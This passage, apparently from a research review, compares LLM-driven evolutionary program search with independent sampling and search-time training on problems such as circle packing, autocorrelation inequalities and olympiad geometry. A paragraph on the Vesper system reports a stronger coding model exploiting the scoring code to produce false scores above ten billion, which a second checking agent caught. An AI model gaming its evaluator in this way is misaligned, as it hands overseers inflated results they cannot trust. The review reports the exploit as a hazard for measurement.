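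But an upgrade could also improve a model's first answers without improving its ability to refine them. Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral, had a slightly higher zero-shot average than Mistral 24B (44.3 against 42.8) but a much lower final average (70.4 against 81.6). With only two runs per task, these differences could be due to chance, though Weindel and Heckel also found that reasoning could hurt a FunSearch-style search. If developers tune general models mainly for correct first answers, refinement may improve more slowly than benchmark scores. Developers could also train a model specifically to refine, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, and its search performance would then depend less on progress in general models.

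The few comparisons across generations so far also show gains in search. Among OpenAI's models in the fifteen-model study, the final average rose from 59.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 70.1 for GPT-4o mini and 77.4 for GPT-4o. Qwen3 did better than Qwen2.5 on all three of Gupta and colleagues' problems. Both cases support the weak claim, but the strong claim needs a longer series, because neither case shows whether the gains continue once models are as capable as those of 2026.

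## What the search adds when both sides get the same number of tokens

Running the same model with and without the search loop shows how much of a result comes from the loop, which comparing models within one loop can't show. Without the loop, the model writes many programs from the task description alone, and the evaluator picks the best. This is called independent sampling. The model, task and evaluator are the same as in an evolutionary search, so a difference in the final score comes from letting the model build on earlier programs. If evolution barely beats sampling with the same number of tokens, most of the result comes from the model.

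Independent sampling still needs an evaluator and often thousands of attempts. A small difference between it and the search therefore counts against only the part of the search hypothesis about how a harness chooses and reuses programs. The number of attempts could still matter a great deal.

The two sides also need equal budgets. AlphaEvolve also did worse without evolution, but it is unclear what its compute budget included. *EvoX* (2026), which introduced one of the newer search methods, defines the budget as a fixed number of evaluation steps, and many papers similarly count proposals. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) argue that this favours evolution, because one of its proposals uses far more tokens than one independent sample.

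### The price of a proposal

Oved and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, for 600 runs on five tasks. Three tasks concern computer systems: scheduling requests to servers that run language models (PRISM), sending data cheaply to many cloud locations (Cloudcast), and ordering database transactions so they finish sooner. The other two are circle packing and the Heilbronn triangle problem, which Gupta and colleagues also used.

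The team tested three search methods: OpenEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its rule for choosing earlier programs; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it runs. Each method ran 40 times on each task, with 200 proposals per run. For comparison, the team drew 8,000 independent samples per task.

A proposal used about 23,000 tokens on average with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 34,000 with AdaEvolve. A sample used between 4,100 and 6,000, depending on the task. Most of the gap comes from the prompt, which in an evolutionary search contains the program to be edited and some stored programs. These programs grow as the run goes on. Some proposals also take several calls to the model, because a call fails or the method calls the model for advice on how to search.

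Suppose each method gets 30 million tokens on the Heilbronn problem. AdaEvolve uses about 34,100 tokens per proposal there and sampling uses about 4,100 per program, so AdaEvolve can make roughly 880 proposals while sampling can generate 7,300 programs. Comparing them at equal numbers of proposals would stop sampling at 880 programs, after only 3.6 million tokens, about an eighth of AdaEvolve's budget. It would also be unfair to OpenEvolve, which uses about 18,000 tokens per proposal on this problem and could make nearly 1,670 proposals with the same 30 million tokens.

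### A small advantage on most tasks

With the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of task and method. On another pair, Cloudcast with OpenEvolve, sampling scored 1% higher, though that difference could be chance. The remaining three pairs were all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution scored 23% to 28% higher. Oved and colleagues think that on this problem, editing a good program keeps improving it for a long time, whereas on the others a fresh attempt is almost as good.

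Giving both sides the same number of tokens, rather than the same number of proposals, reduced evolution's average advantage from 9% to 7%. Even at equal proposals, the advantage was 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs. Checking the programs made a larger difference on transaction scheduling. AdaEvolve's best program appeared to score five times as much as the best sample, but it had scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. When programs had to schedule all 300, the advantage fell to 2%.

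The extra samples made little difference because sampling had almost stopped improving. The last doubling of the number of samples raised the score by less than 1.5% on four tasks and by 3.6% on Cloudcast. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, at 28 to 48 million tokens depending on the task. The comparison ended there because the samples ran out, at about a fifth of the tokens the evolutionary runs used in total. Oved and colleagues therefore describe their margins as lower bounds. With a much larger budget, the search could matter more than these figures suggest.

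A small percentage can also be important. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, reports scores from what appear to be the same runs. In circle packing, the score is the sum of the radii of 26 circles in a unit square. EvoX's best score in 40 runs was 2.636, so a 4% advantage means the best samples reached about 2.55 at most. The record before AlphaEvolve was 2.634, and AlphaEvolve raised it to just under 2.636. The 4% therefore separates a packing well short of the old record from one that beats it. That difference matters a great deal to a user who wants a record, but little to one who only needs a decent packing.

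### Why the model changes the value of the search

Oved and colleagues repeated parts of the comparison using two other models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on the mathematical tasks and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the systems tasks. The table gives evolution's advantage over independent sampling when both use the same number of tokens, as a range across the three search methods.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
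|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% | – |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% | – |
| Cloudcast | −1% to 5% | – | 53% to 59% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | – | 15% to 25% |
| PRISM | under 1% | – | 6% to 15% |

The value of the search depends heavily on the model, even when the task and the search method stay the same. Haiku's results are close to those of GPT-5 mini, but Gemini's are very different. Evolution's average advantage was 30% with Gemini. With GPT-5 mini, it was only about 2% on the nine pairs tested with both models. The paper gives 7% for GPT-5 mini, but that average includes the Heilbronn and circle-packing tasks, which Gemini was not tested on.

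Differences in price don't explain this, because Gemini's average advantage was almost the same, at 31%, when both sides got the same number of proposals. Gemini may have written worse programs from scratch, which left more for the search to improve, or it may have been better at improving the programs it saw. Both explanations are plausible, since Zhang and colleagues found in a study of fifteen models that a model's direct ability is distinct from its skill at searching. The ratios alone aren't enough to distinguish between them.

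If the search mainly makes up for poor first attempts, swapping the model inside a hybrid could understate how much better the new model is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model's best sample scores 100 and the search adds 30%, while a new model's best sample scores 125 and the search adds 2%. The new model is 25% better on its own, but the hybrid's score falls slightly, from 130 to 127.5. The upgrade would have made most of the search unnecessary, and the hybrid's owner could get nearly the same result at lower cost without it. But going by the hybrid's score, the owner would conclude that the upgrade had failed.

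Results from two models aren't enough to show whether search adds less as models improve, and weak models don't always gain much from it. *EvoFlux* (2026) used evolutionary search to help small models arrange software tools into working sequences, which is a different kind of task from discovery. With a larger search budget, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 3.94, about level with a leading model's 3.85. Two other small models, Llama 3.2 3B and SmolLM3 3B, also improved, but only to 2.45 and 2.15. *EvoFlux* concludes that search amplifies useful structure in a model's proposals but doesn't create it.

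### Simple methods on AlphaEvolve's problems

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared sampling with ShinkaEvolve, a full evolutionary system, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. They also tested sequential sampling, in which the model is given three earlier programs chosen at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of score.

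ShinkaEvolve used three sizes of Gemini 2.5, while the two simple methods used only the largest, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The table shows five of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's scores for reference. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

| Problem | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
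|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |

Independent sampling fell behind on the Heilbronn problem, where GPT-5 mini also gained the most from search, but sequential sampling matched AlphaEvolve's score. The model evidently benefits from seeing earlier programs on this problem, though the harness may not need a complicated rule for choosing them.

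The scores also suggest that independent sampling gets much better with a better model. On circle packing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.632 with at most 2,000 samples, whereas GPT-5 mini reached no more than about 2.55 with up to 8,000. On the Heilbronn problem, Gemini reached 0.0334 and GPT-5 mini no more than about 0.028. This fits the model hypothesis, but the two teams did not match their prompts or the time each program could run, so this is not a controlled comparison of the models.

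Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and single runs can give the wrong ranking. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, EvoX came last of the three search methods on Cloudcast when each had one run, but first when each had 40. The best way to divide a budget also differed between methods. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 proposals and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Testing two language models in the same system with one long run each could also rank them wrongly if one improves steadily and the other depends on a lucky start.

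The team also tested two other kinds of work. On ten problems that require a fast approximate algorithm, with 50 programs per problem, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning contests with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such contests, on six, but independent sampling did so on only two. Programs for these contests almost never ran at the first attempt, so the team had to let both simple methods correct their errors, which shows that feedback was necessary even if a full evolutionary search was not.

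How people stated a problem often mattered more than the search method. One example is the uncertainty inequality, which limits how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be confined. A lower score is better. AlphaEvolve had improved the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in the new comparison also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation so that programs could adjust eight coefficients instead of four, and rescaled it to avoid numerical errors. With the new formulation, all three methods reached 0.3482. Human experts made that change, not the model or the search method.

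Prompts can also distort a comparison. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt's writers had tuned it to correct ShinkaEvolve's mistakes.

### Editing only the best program

In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tested a method between independent sampling and a full evolutionary system. In each round, the model writes either 64 or 512 separate edits of the best program so far. The best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well, and the method discards everything else. It has no store of varied programs and no separate populations.

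In the baseline, the model proposed the same number of edits to the original program, so its prompts also contained code. Matching the number of answers therefore probably came much closer to matching the number of tokens than it would have if the baseline prompts had contained only a task description.

The team used a different open model for each of three problems, with three runs per method. With gpt-oss-20b on circle packing, building on the best program gave a clear gain. With OLMo 3.1 32B on sums and differences of sets, the methods did about equally well. The third problem, Erdős' minimum overlap, asks how small the largest overlap between a function and its complement can be as one slides past the other. There, with Mistral Small 3.1, building on the best program found the best single result, but repeatedly editing the original program also had a high average. Because the problem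 and the model changed together, we can't tell from this experiment which of them determined how much the search helped.

The gain on circle packing is compatible with the small advantage that Oved and colleagues found there, because a few per cent on that problem is enough to turn an ordinary packing into a record. Beck and colleagues reached 2.635983 in 14 rounds of 512 edits. This beat the best earlier published result by less than a hundred-millionth, so a better model or search could probably improve the result very little.

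The result on sets, about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score, seems to have depended more on knowledge than on search. The starting program looked only at whole numbers below 250, but numbers in the best known sets may run into the millions. The team tried again with gpt-oss-20b, no starting program, more time per test and a hint about what good sets look like. The score rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's. A better model may have contributed, but so may any of the other changes.

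On the minimum-overlap problem, the team also tried adding several common parts of an evolutionary system, including separate populations, multiple earlier programs in the prompt and a preference for unusual programs. None of these improved the results. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues, who found no harness reliably better than always editing the best program.

### Fewer candidates with more work on each

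A system can also use its tokens to do more work on each candidate instead of producing more candidates. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) compares the two approaches on circle packing. The paper's system, Vesper, gives each candidate to a coding agent, a model that can read files, run programs and correct its own errors over many steps. OpenEvolve has the model write each candidate in a single answer. Both systems had 40 million tokens per run, and the table gives the best score from two runs.

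| System and model | Candidates | Tokens per candidate | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesper, GPT-5.2 Codex | 452 | 89,600 | 2.63599 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.2 Codex | 1,510 | 26,500 | 2.54142 |
| Vesper, GPT-5.1 Codex mini | 110 | 369,600 | 2.63586 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.1 Codex mini | 1,487 | 26,900 | 2.48092 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that thinking more deeply about fewer algorithms is more efficient. Changing the harness also made a bigger difference than changing the model. In OpenEvolve, the stronger model scored 0.06 more than the weaker one. Switching from OpenEvolve to Vesper raised the stronger model's score by 0.09 and the weaker model's by 0.15. The two models were almost level in Vesper, but both had nearly reached the best known score, so the stronger one had almost no room to do better.

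OpenEvolve might have done better if its budget had been split into several shorter runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, which used GPT-5 mini, single OpenEvolve runs of 200 proposals averaged 2.547 on the same problem, and the best of 40 runs reached 2.623. The 1,510 candidates in the table would have been enough for seven runs of that length. Spending more on one long run was not enough to match Vesper. With the same budget as the larger version of Vesper, about $390, OpenEvolve produced 4,239 candidates with GPT-5.2, and its best score was only 2.502.

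Deeper thought alone probably doesn't explain the result either. A Vesper agent can write a program, test it, see what went wrong and try again before it submits anything, so one candidate may be the product of several attempts. Part of the search therefore happens inside the agent's session. This may be why Weindel and Heckel found no benefit from longer reasoning in their FunSearch-style search, where the model could not run its function before submitting it. Because both Vesper and OpenEvolve used evolution between candidates, the experiment also doesn't show whether Vesper needed it. Seven thousand independent samples and a few hundred agent sessions could both be good uses of 40 million tokens, but this study tested only the agent sessions.

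The stronger model also exploited the scoring code more often. When Vesper used a second agent to check each candidate program, that agent rejected between 8% and 17% of GPT-5.2 Codex's programs for such exploits, and none of GPT-5.1 Codex mini's. Without that check, the stronger model produced false scores above ten billion on a task whose best known score is 2.636. Smaller exploits would be harder to notice and could inflate the measured gain from swapping models.

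*AgentDiscover* (2026) gives the model even more control over the search. A coding agent chooses which past attempts in a database to build on, instead of following a fixed selection rule. The paper reports that this beat earlier systems at lower cost, and matched or improved the best published result on all eleven of its standard tasks. A new base model in such a system would change both the programs and how the search chooses among them. Comparing the system with independent sampling would still measure how much building on earlier work adds, but much of that gain would now come from the model too.

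## Systems that train their own model for the problem

The searches described so far kept the base model's weights frozen, so the model could learn from an earlier program only if that program appeared in its prompt. Some systems also train the model, either on the single problem they are trying to solve or on a whole field such as olympiad geometry. If this training can make up for a weaker general model, discovery systems could improve without a new general model, as the domain-training hypothesis predicts.

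### How a search trains its model

Search-time training updates the model's weights on one problem while the search on that problem is still running. The loop runs as usual until the evaluator has scored a batch of proposals. Three more steps follow:

1. The scores become rewards.
2. A training algorithm adjusts the weights so that proposals like the high-scoring ones become more likely and proposals like the low-scoring ones become less likely.
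3. The search goes on with the changed model, and its new proposals provide the next training data.

This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of from human-written examples.

Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs*, added this kind of training to a FunSearch-style search and called the result EvoTune. EvoTune trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. It splits the answers with working programs into a better half and a worse half, then randomly pairs answers from one half with answers from the other. It also pairs answers whose programs failed with answers whose programs worked. Because such training can make a model's answers too alike, EvoTune limits how far the model can move from its original version.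 It also starts each round of training from the original weights, using good programs from the whole search so far.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed what the training aims for. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one outstanding solution. Their system, TTT-Discover, compares the proposals that came from the same prompt and gives each one the training weight

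e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR)) − 1

where R is the proposal's reward and β determines how strongly the rule favours the best ones. A positive weight makes similar proposals more likely, and a negative weight makes them less likely. (The full rule also has a penalty for moving too far from the original model.)

Suppose four proposals have rewards of 0, 3, 4 and 5. Ordinary training compares each reward with the average of 3, which gives weights of −3, 0, +1 and +2, so it encourages the last two proposals. With β = 2, TTT-Discover's weights are −1.00, −0.94, −0.53 and +2.47, so it encourages only the best one. TTT-Discover adjusts β during training because a high value early makes training unstable, while a low value later gives small improvements too little weight to learn from.

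TTT-Discover also has its own rule for choosing which earlier solution to build on, which it adapts from game-playing programs. It picks the solution with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

where Q is the best reward that the search has reached from that solution, and P is larger for solutions that rank higher in the store. The number n counts how often the search has built on the solution or its descendants, T is the total for all solutions, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks each time the search uses a solution, so less-explored ones eventually get a turn.

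### Does a stronger starting model still help?

Surina and colleagues tested EvoTune with three small models on three tasks: bin packing, guiding a search for short tours through a set of cities, and fitting blocks onto a grid. Each model had ten runs per task with training and ten without, and each run produced 22,400 programs. The table shows how far, on average, the 50 best programs fell short of the best possible result, without and with training.

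| Model | Parameters (billions) | Bin packing | Tours | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 4.35 → 3.73 | 2.565 → 2.554 | 0.148 → 0.126 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 3.8 | 3.60 → 3.12 | 2.583 → 2.551 | 0.125 → 0.115 |
| Granite 3.1 | 2 | 3.33 → 3.18 | 2.534 → 2.504 | 0.111 → 0.105 |

Training improved all nine results. But Granite without training still beat Llama with training on every task, so starting with a better model could help more than training a worse one. Training changed the order of the models on bin packing, where Phi overtook Granite. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 1.02 to 0.61 on bin packing and from 0.037 to 0.021 on the block task, but the gap on tours stayed at about 0.05.

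The comparison gives both sides the same number of programs but leaves out the computation used for training, which Surina and colleagues did not measure. A search with an untrained model could use that computation to generate more programs. In eight of the nine cases, the trained model's results after 16,000 programs were better than the untrained model's after 22,400. Training was therefore usually worth at least 40% more programs, though it may have used more computation than generating them would have.

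*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with a larger difference in ability: ProRL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning. The experiments fit on eight A100 graphics processors. Each step of the search produced 512 programs. The runs without training continued for longer than those with it, which partly makes up for the extra compute that training uses. The table gives the average over three runs.

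| Task | ProRL 1.5B, untrained | ProRL 1.5B, trained | Qwen3 8B, untrained | Qwen3 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.099 | 2.350 | 2.63595 | 2.63598 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.677 | 1.641 | 1.549 | 1.521 |
| Largest determinant (higher) | 0.492 | 0.481 | 0.552 | 0.570 |

The last task is to fill a 29 × 29 matrix with 1s and −1s so that its determinant is as large as possible. It was the only task on which training did not improve every average score, although the small model's best trained run (0.564) beat its best untrained one (0.538).

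On all three tasks, switching to the larger model helped more than training the smaller one. On the autocorrelation problem, the switch improved the average by 0.128, compared with 0.035 for training. The untrained larger model also produced no more programs than the trained smaller one. The two models differ in their earlier training as well as their size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. But it is good evidence that a model's ability before the search still matters when the search trains it.

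ThetaEvolve also set two records, but neither shows that search-time training was needed. Its 8-billion-parameter model beat AlphaEvolve on circle packing even in the untrained runs. On the first autocorrelation inequality, it improved AlphaEvolve's 1.503164 to 1.503133, but that search started from AlphaEvolve's solution and involved no training. A search that started from a much simpler program reached only 1.5068. On the other three tasks, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 for ideas to put in the prompts, so leading general models also helped indirectly.

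Training on one problem seems to have taught the model how to improve programs in general. Wang and colleagues took the 1.5-billion-parameter model after 150 steps of training on circle packing and used it on the other two tasks without further training. The average results were clearly better than the original model's, and often as good as in runs that had trained on those tasks. Correct formatting doesn't explain the gain, because a version rewarded only for following the format did no better than the original model on the autocorrelation problem. The result supports Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that developers could train a model specifically to refine earlier solutions.

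### An open model against AlphaEvolve

TTT-Discover used a much larger open model, gpt-oss-120b (about 120 billion parameters). Each run had 50 rounds of 512 proposals, or 25,600 proposals, and cost around $500. The table compares its results with those of AlphaEvolve and the same open model without training on the problem. Lower values are better for Erdős' minimum overlap problem and the first autocorrelation inequality, and higher values are better for the second.

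| System | Base model | First autocorrelation | Second autocorrelation | Minimum overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Gemini 2.0 | 1.50530 | 0.8962 | 0.380924 |
| AlphaEvolve, November 2025 | Gemini 2.0 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 | 0.380924 |
| Independent sampling | gpt-oss-120b | 1.51004 | 0.9344 | 0.380906 |
| OpenEvolve | gpt-oss-120b | 1.50719 | 0.9449 | 0.380965 |
| TTT-Discover | Qwen3 8B | 1.50525 | 0.9472 | 0.380932 |
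| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b | 1.50287 | 0.9591 | 0.380876 |

TTT-Discover set new records on two of the three problems with the larger model. It did better with that model than with Qwen3 8B on all three, so the starting model still mattered.

The results for Qwen3 8B are the best evidence here that training can replace general ability. On both autocorrelation problems, the trained 8-billion-parameter model did better than gpt-oss-120b did without training, whether the larger model used OpenEvolve or independent sampling. The comparison with OpenEvolve isn't entirely fair, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that its prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of room to finish its answer. On the minimum overlap problem, however, gpt-oss-120b did better with independent sampling than Qwen3 8B did with training.

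Independent sampling alone also beat AlphaEvolve on minimum overlap, by more than a third of the difference between AlphaEvolve's bound and TTT-Discover's. Because this method involves no training on the problem and no evolution, the gain could have come from a better base model than Gemini 2.0, a larger budget, or both.

### Training needs the search

The clearest test of the training itself used a different problem, speeding up an operation from AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The best human entry in a programming competition took 1,371 microseconds on an H100 graphics processor. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran their system with and without training, and with and without building on earlier programs, using the same number of proposals each time.

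| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt starts from scratch | 5,352 microseconds | 5,274 microseconds |
| Attempts build on earlier programs | 2,061 microseconds | 1,203 microseconds |

Training achieved almost nothing without the search. When the search built on earlier programs, training cut the time by a further 42% and let the system beat the best human entry. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

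Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with ThetaEvolve. Training that always started from the initial program did much worse than the full system, and even worse than the search without training. They explain that the model is extremely unlikely to write an advanced program in one step, so it almost never gets rewarded for one. Building on earlier programs divides the task into small improvements that the model can make and learn from.

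The training goal also mattered. With ordinary training on the average reward, the best program took 1,986 microseconds, only slightly faster than with no training, so most of the benefit came from the rule that favours the best proposals. Surina and colleagues saw a related problem in EvoTune, where training almost always raised the average score but needed careful tuning to improve the best programs. Anyone who swaps the base model in such a system may have to retune the training, or the new model could look worse than it is.

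The other tasks show how much the benefit varies. In a past scheduling contest, TTT-Discover narrowly beat both the best human and ALE-Agent, which had used Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. In a geometry contest, it scored 1.6% higher than ShinkaEvolve, which had used several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An open model trained on the problem could therefore match or beat some of the leading closed models of the time, although the harnesses and budgets also differed.

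By contrast, training added little on the task of removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. On two test sets, TTT-Discover scored 0.71 and 0.73, while OpenEvolve scored 0.70 and 0.71 using the same model without that training. On another graphics-processor task, TTT-Discover did no better than the top human entry.

### AlphaGeometry 2: a model for one field

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry systems use a language model trained in advance on one field, geometry. A symbolic engine first applies fixed rules to derive everything it can from the points, lines and circles in a problem. If this doesn't yield a proof, the language model proposes an extra point and the engine tries again. For example, adding the midpoint of the third side helps prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, because a line from that midpoint to the opposite corner divides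 the triangle into two identical halves.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 geometry problems from the 2000 to 2024 International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO), a competition for secondary-school students. Its predecessor solved 27, and the figure for an average gold medallist was about 41. The general reasoning models in the same comparison, OpenAI's o1 and an early "thinking" version of Gemini, solved none.

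The rise from 27 to 42 doesn't measure progress in the language model, because the team improved nearly everything else at the same time:

- *Problem language.* The first system could express 66% of the problems in its formal language, and the second 88%.
- *Symbolic engine.* On a set of 25 problems, the new engine finished in 3.4 seconds on average instead of nearly 20 minutes. It can also reason about two differently named points that turn out to be the same.
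- *Training data.* The team generated about 300 million theorems from random diagrams, up from 100 million, and the diagrams could be twice as large.
- *Search.* Several searches with different settings and models run side by side and share the facts they prove.
- *Language model.* The new model has Gemini's architecture and also receives a list of what the engine has already derived.

The change in problem language alone could explain much of the rise. The first system solved 27 of the 33 problems it could express, or 82%. At the same rate, it would have solved 36 of the 44 that the new language covers, nine more than before. This estimate is rough, because the newly covered problems may be easier or harder than the rest. The faster engine also allows many more attempts in the same time. Without a language model, the new engine solved 16 problems, only two more than the old one.

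The team trained some models with Gemini's architecture from scratch on geometry alone, without Gemini's general knowledge. It also took a Gemini model with 3.3 billion parameters, already trained on public mathematics data, and trained it further on the same geometry data. Comparing them directly tests whether general mathematical training helps a specialist system.

Chervonyi and colleagues found that a pretrained model solved as many geometry problems as a model of the same size trained from scratch, and as many as some smaller models. The pretrained model predicted the geometry data better at first, but the model trained from scratch had caught up after 200 billion tokens. The pretrained model was still useful in combination with others because it proposed slightly different points, and a search using both kinds of model solved more problems than a search using either kind alone.

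AlphaGeometry 2 provides the strongest evidence in the field for training a separate, specialist model. With enough data from one domain, starting from a general model no longer made a difference. But geometry is an unusual case, because a program can generate unlimited correct theorems and the symbolic engine does most of the reasoning. The language model's task is narrow, so broader knowledge may add little. After only about 200 million tokens of training, one AlphaGeometry 2 model solved 27 problems, as many as the whole first AlphaGeometry system solved.

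Later work suggests that olympiad geometry may not need a trained model. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes HAGeo, which chooses the extra points by rules of thumb. On a set of 30 IMO problems, adding points at random solved 25, as many as the first AlphaGeometry. HAGeo's rules solved 28, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30. Much of the trained model's apparent skill could therefore come from trying many constructions with a good engine, as the search hypothesis predicts. That would also help explain why pretraining in mathematics brought no improvement.

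### AlphaProof and the translated problems

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, depends on general models in more ways. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it learns to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, AlphaProof starts with a pretrained language model and trains it with a method like that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. The model attempts a proof, Lean checks it, and the result becomes a reward.

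This training needs a huge supply of formal statements, but people write most mathematics in ordinary language. According to a DAIR.AI summary of the paper, DeepMind therefore used a system based on Gemini to translate about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with a success rate of 60% for a single attempt. Some of the mistranslations may still have been useful, because a statement that differs from the original problem can still be a good exercise, and Lean would reject any faulty proof of it.

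Like TTT-Discover, AlphaProof trains at search time. For a hard problem, it generates many variants, including easier ones, and continues its reinforcement learning on those, whereas TTT-Discover trains directly on the target problem. This works for TTT-Discover because its rewards are graded, so a slightly faster program gets a slightly higher score. A proof attempt either passes or fails, so a model that can't yet prove the target would get no reward to learn from. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that TTT-Discover doesn't yet work for problems with pass-or-fail rewards.

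At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Nature Asia (2025) describes their combined result as equivalent to a silver medallist's score.

A better general model could improve AlphaProof by providing better starting weights or by translating more problems correctly. Translation produces AlphaProof's training data, so a better translator could improve the prover itself. The olympiad result doesn't show how large that effect is, because it comes from the whole system with one set of models. AlphaGeometry 2 also uses Gemini as a translator. With a few dozen examples in the prompt, Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 olympiad problems that AlphaGeometry 2's language can express. Better translation would make AlphaGeometry 2 easier to use but would not improve its proofs.

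In 2025, Google DeepMind switched from formal systems to a version of Gemini that wrote its olympiad proofs in ordinary language, and it solved five of the six problems. The model had extra training in mathematics, so it is unclear whether general progress or this training was responsible for its success. But the result does show that a general model with such training could do a task for which the company had built two specialist systems a year earlier.

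### How far training loosens the tie

The amount of domain training probably explains why the starting weights mattered in TTT-Discover but not in AlphaGeometry 2. If the model wrote about 16,000 tokens per proposal, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume in their cost estimate, a full TTT-Discover run would train it on about 410 million tokens of its own answers. The two geometry models became equally good only after training on nearly 500 times as much data. A search on one problem is unlikely to produce that much, so it has to rely on what the model learned about programming and mathematics before the search.

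Search-time training also starts over with each new problem. TTT-Discover trains a model to solve one problem, and its users can then discard the trained weights and start the next project with a newer general model. A specialist prover is harder to upgrade because its developers would have to repeat its long training on the new model.

These systems could benefit from general progress in language models only after a delay, because their owners must be able to change the model's weights, which usually means using an open model. TTT-Discover's progress would then depend on the best open models, while AlphaEvolve can use Google's newest closed ones. Training may make up for this delay on some problems, as it did in the scheduling contest, but it might not add enough on others, such as removing noise from the gene data.

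None of these experiments trained successive generations of a model in the same system, so they can't show whether training helps more or less as models improve. EvoTune's weaker models often gained more from training, which would make the choice of model less important. But if a stronger model makes useful improvements more often, it also has better examples to learn from.

Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could make training on many open problems at once part of the normal post-training of general-purpose models. A model trained this way would already have some of the ability that ThetaEvolve's models had to learn during the search, so switching to it would bring part of the benefit of search-time training without further training.

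## Search systems and bare models on the same tests

Developers have tested both search systems and bare models, which run without an outside search system built for the task, on the ARC puzzles and on FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems. The dates of the scores show how long a search system leads before a newer bare model beats it. If leads are short, a good search system improves results only as much as a few months of general progress in models.

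Most of these tests do not require discovering anything new, because the people who wrote the ARC puzzles and the standard FrontierMath problems already know the answers. FrontierMath Erdős is the exception, because nobody had solved its problems when Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom compiled it in August 2026.

### A search loop for puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verifies scores on 120 puzzles that it doesn't publish. Another 120 are public, and many developers report their own scores on those.

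Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a typical loop. Each candidate is a Python function that turns an input grid into an output grid, and the first candidate returns the input unchanged. The prompt shows the base model an earlier function and the cells that function got wrong. The model then describes the rule in ordinary language and writes a new function. After at most 16 rounds, the loop submits answers from the best functions.

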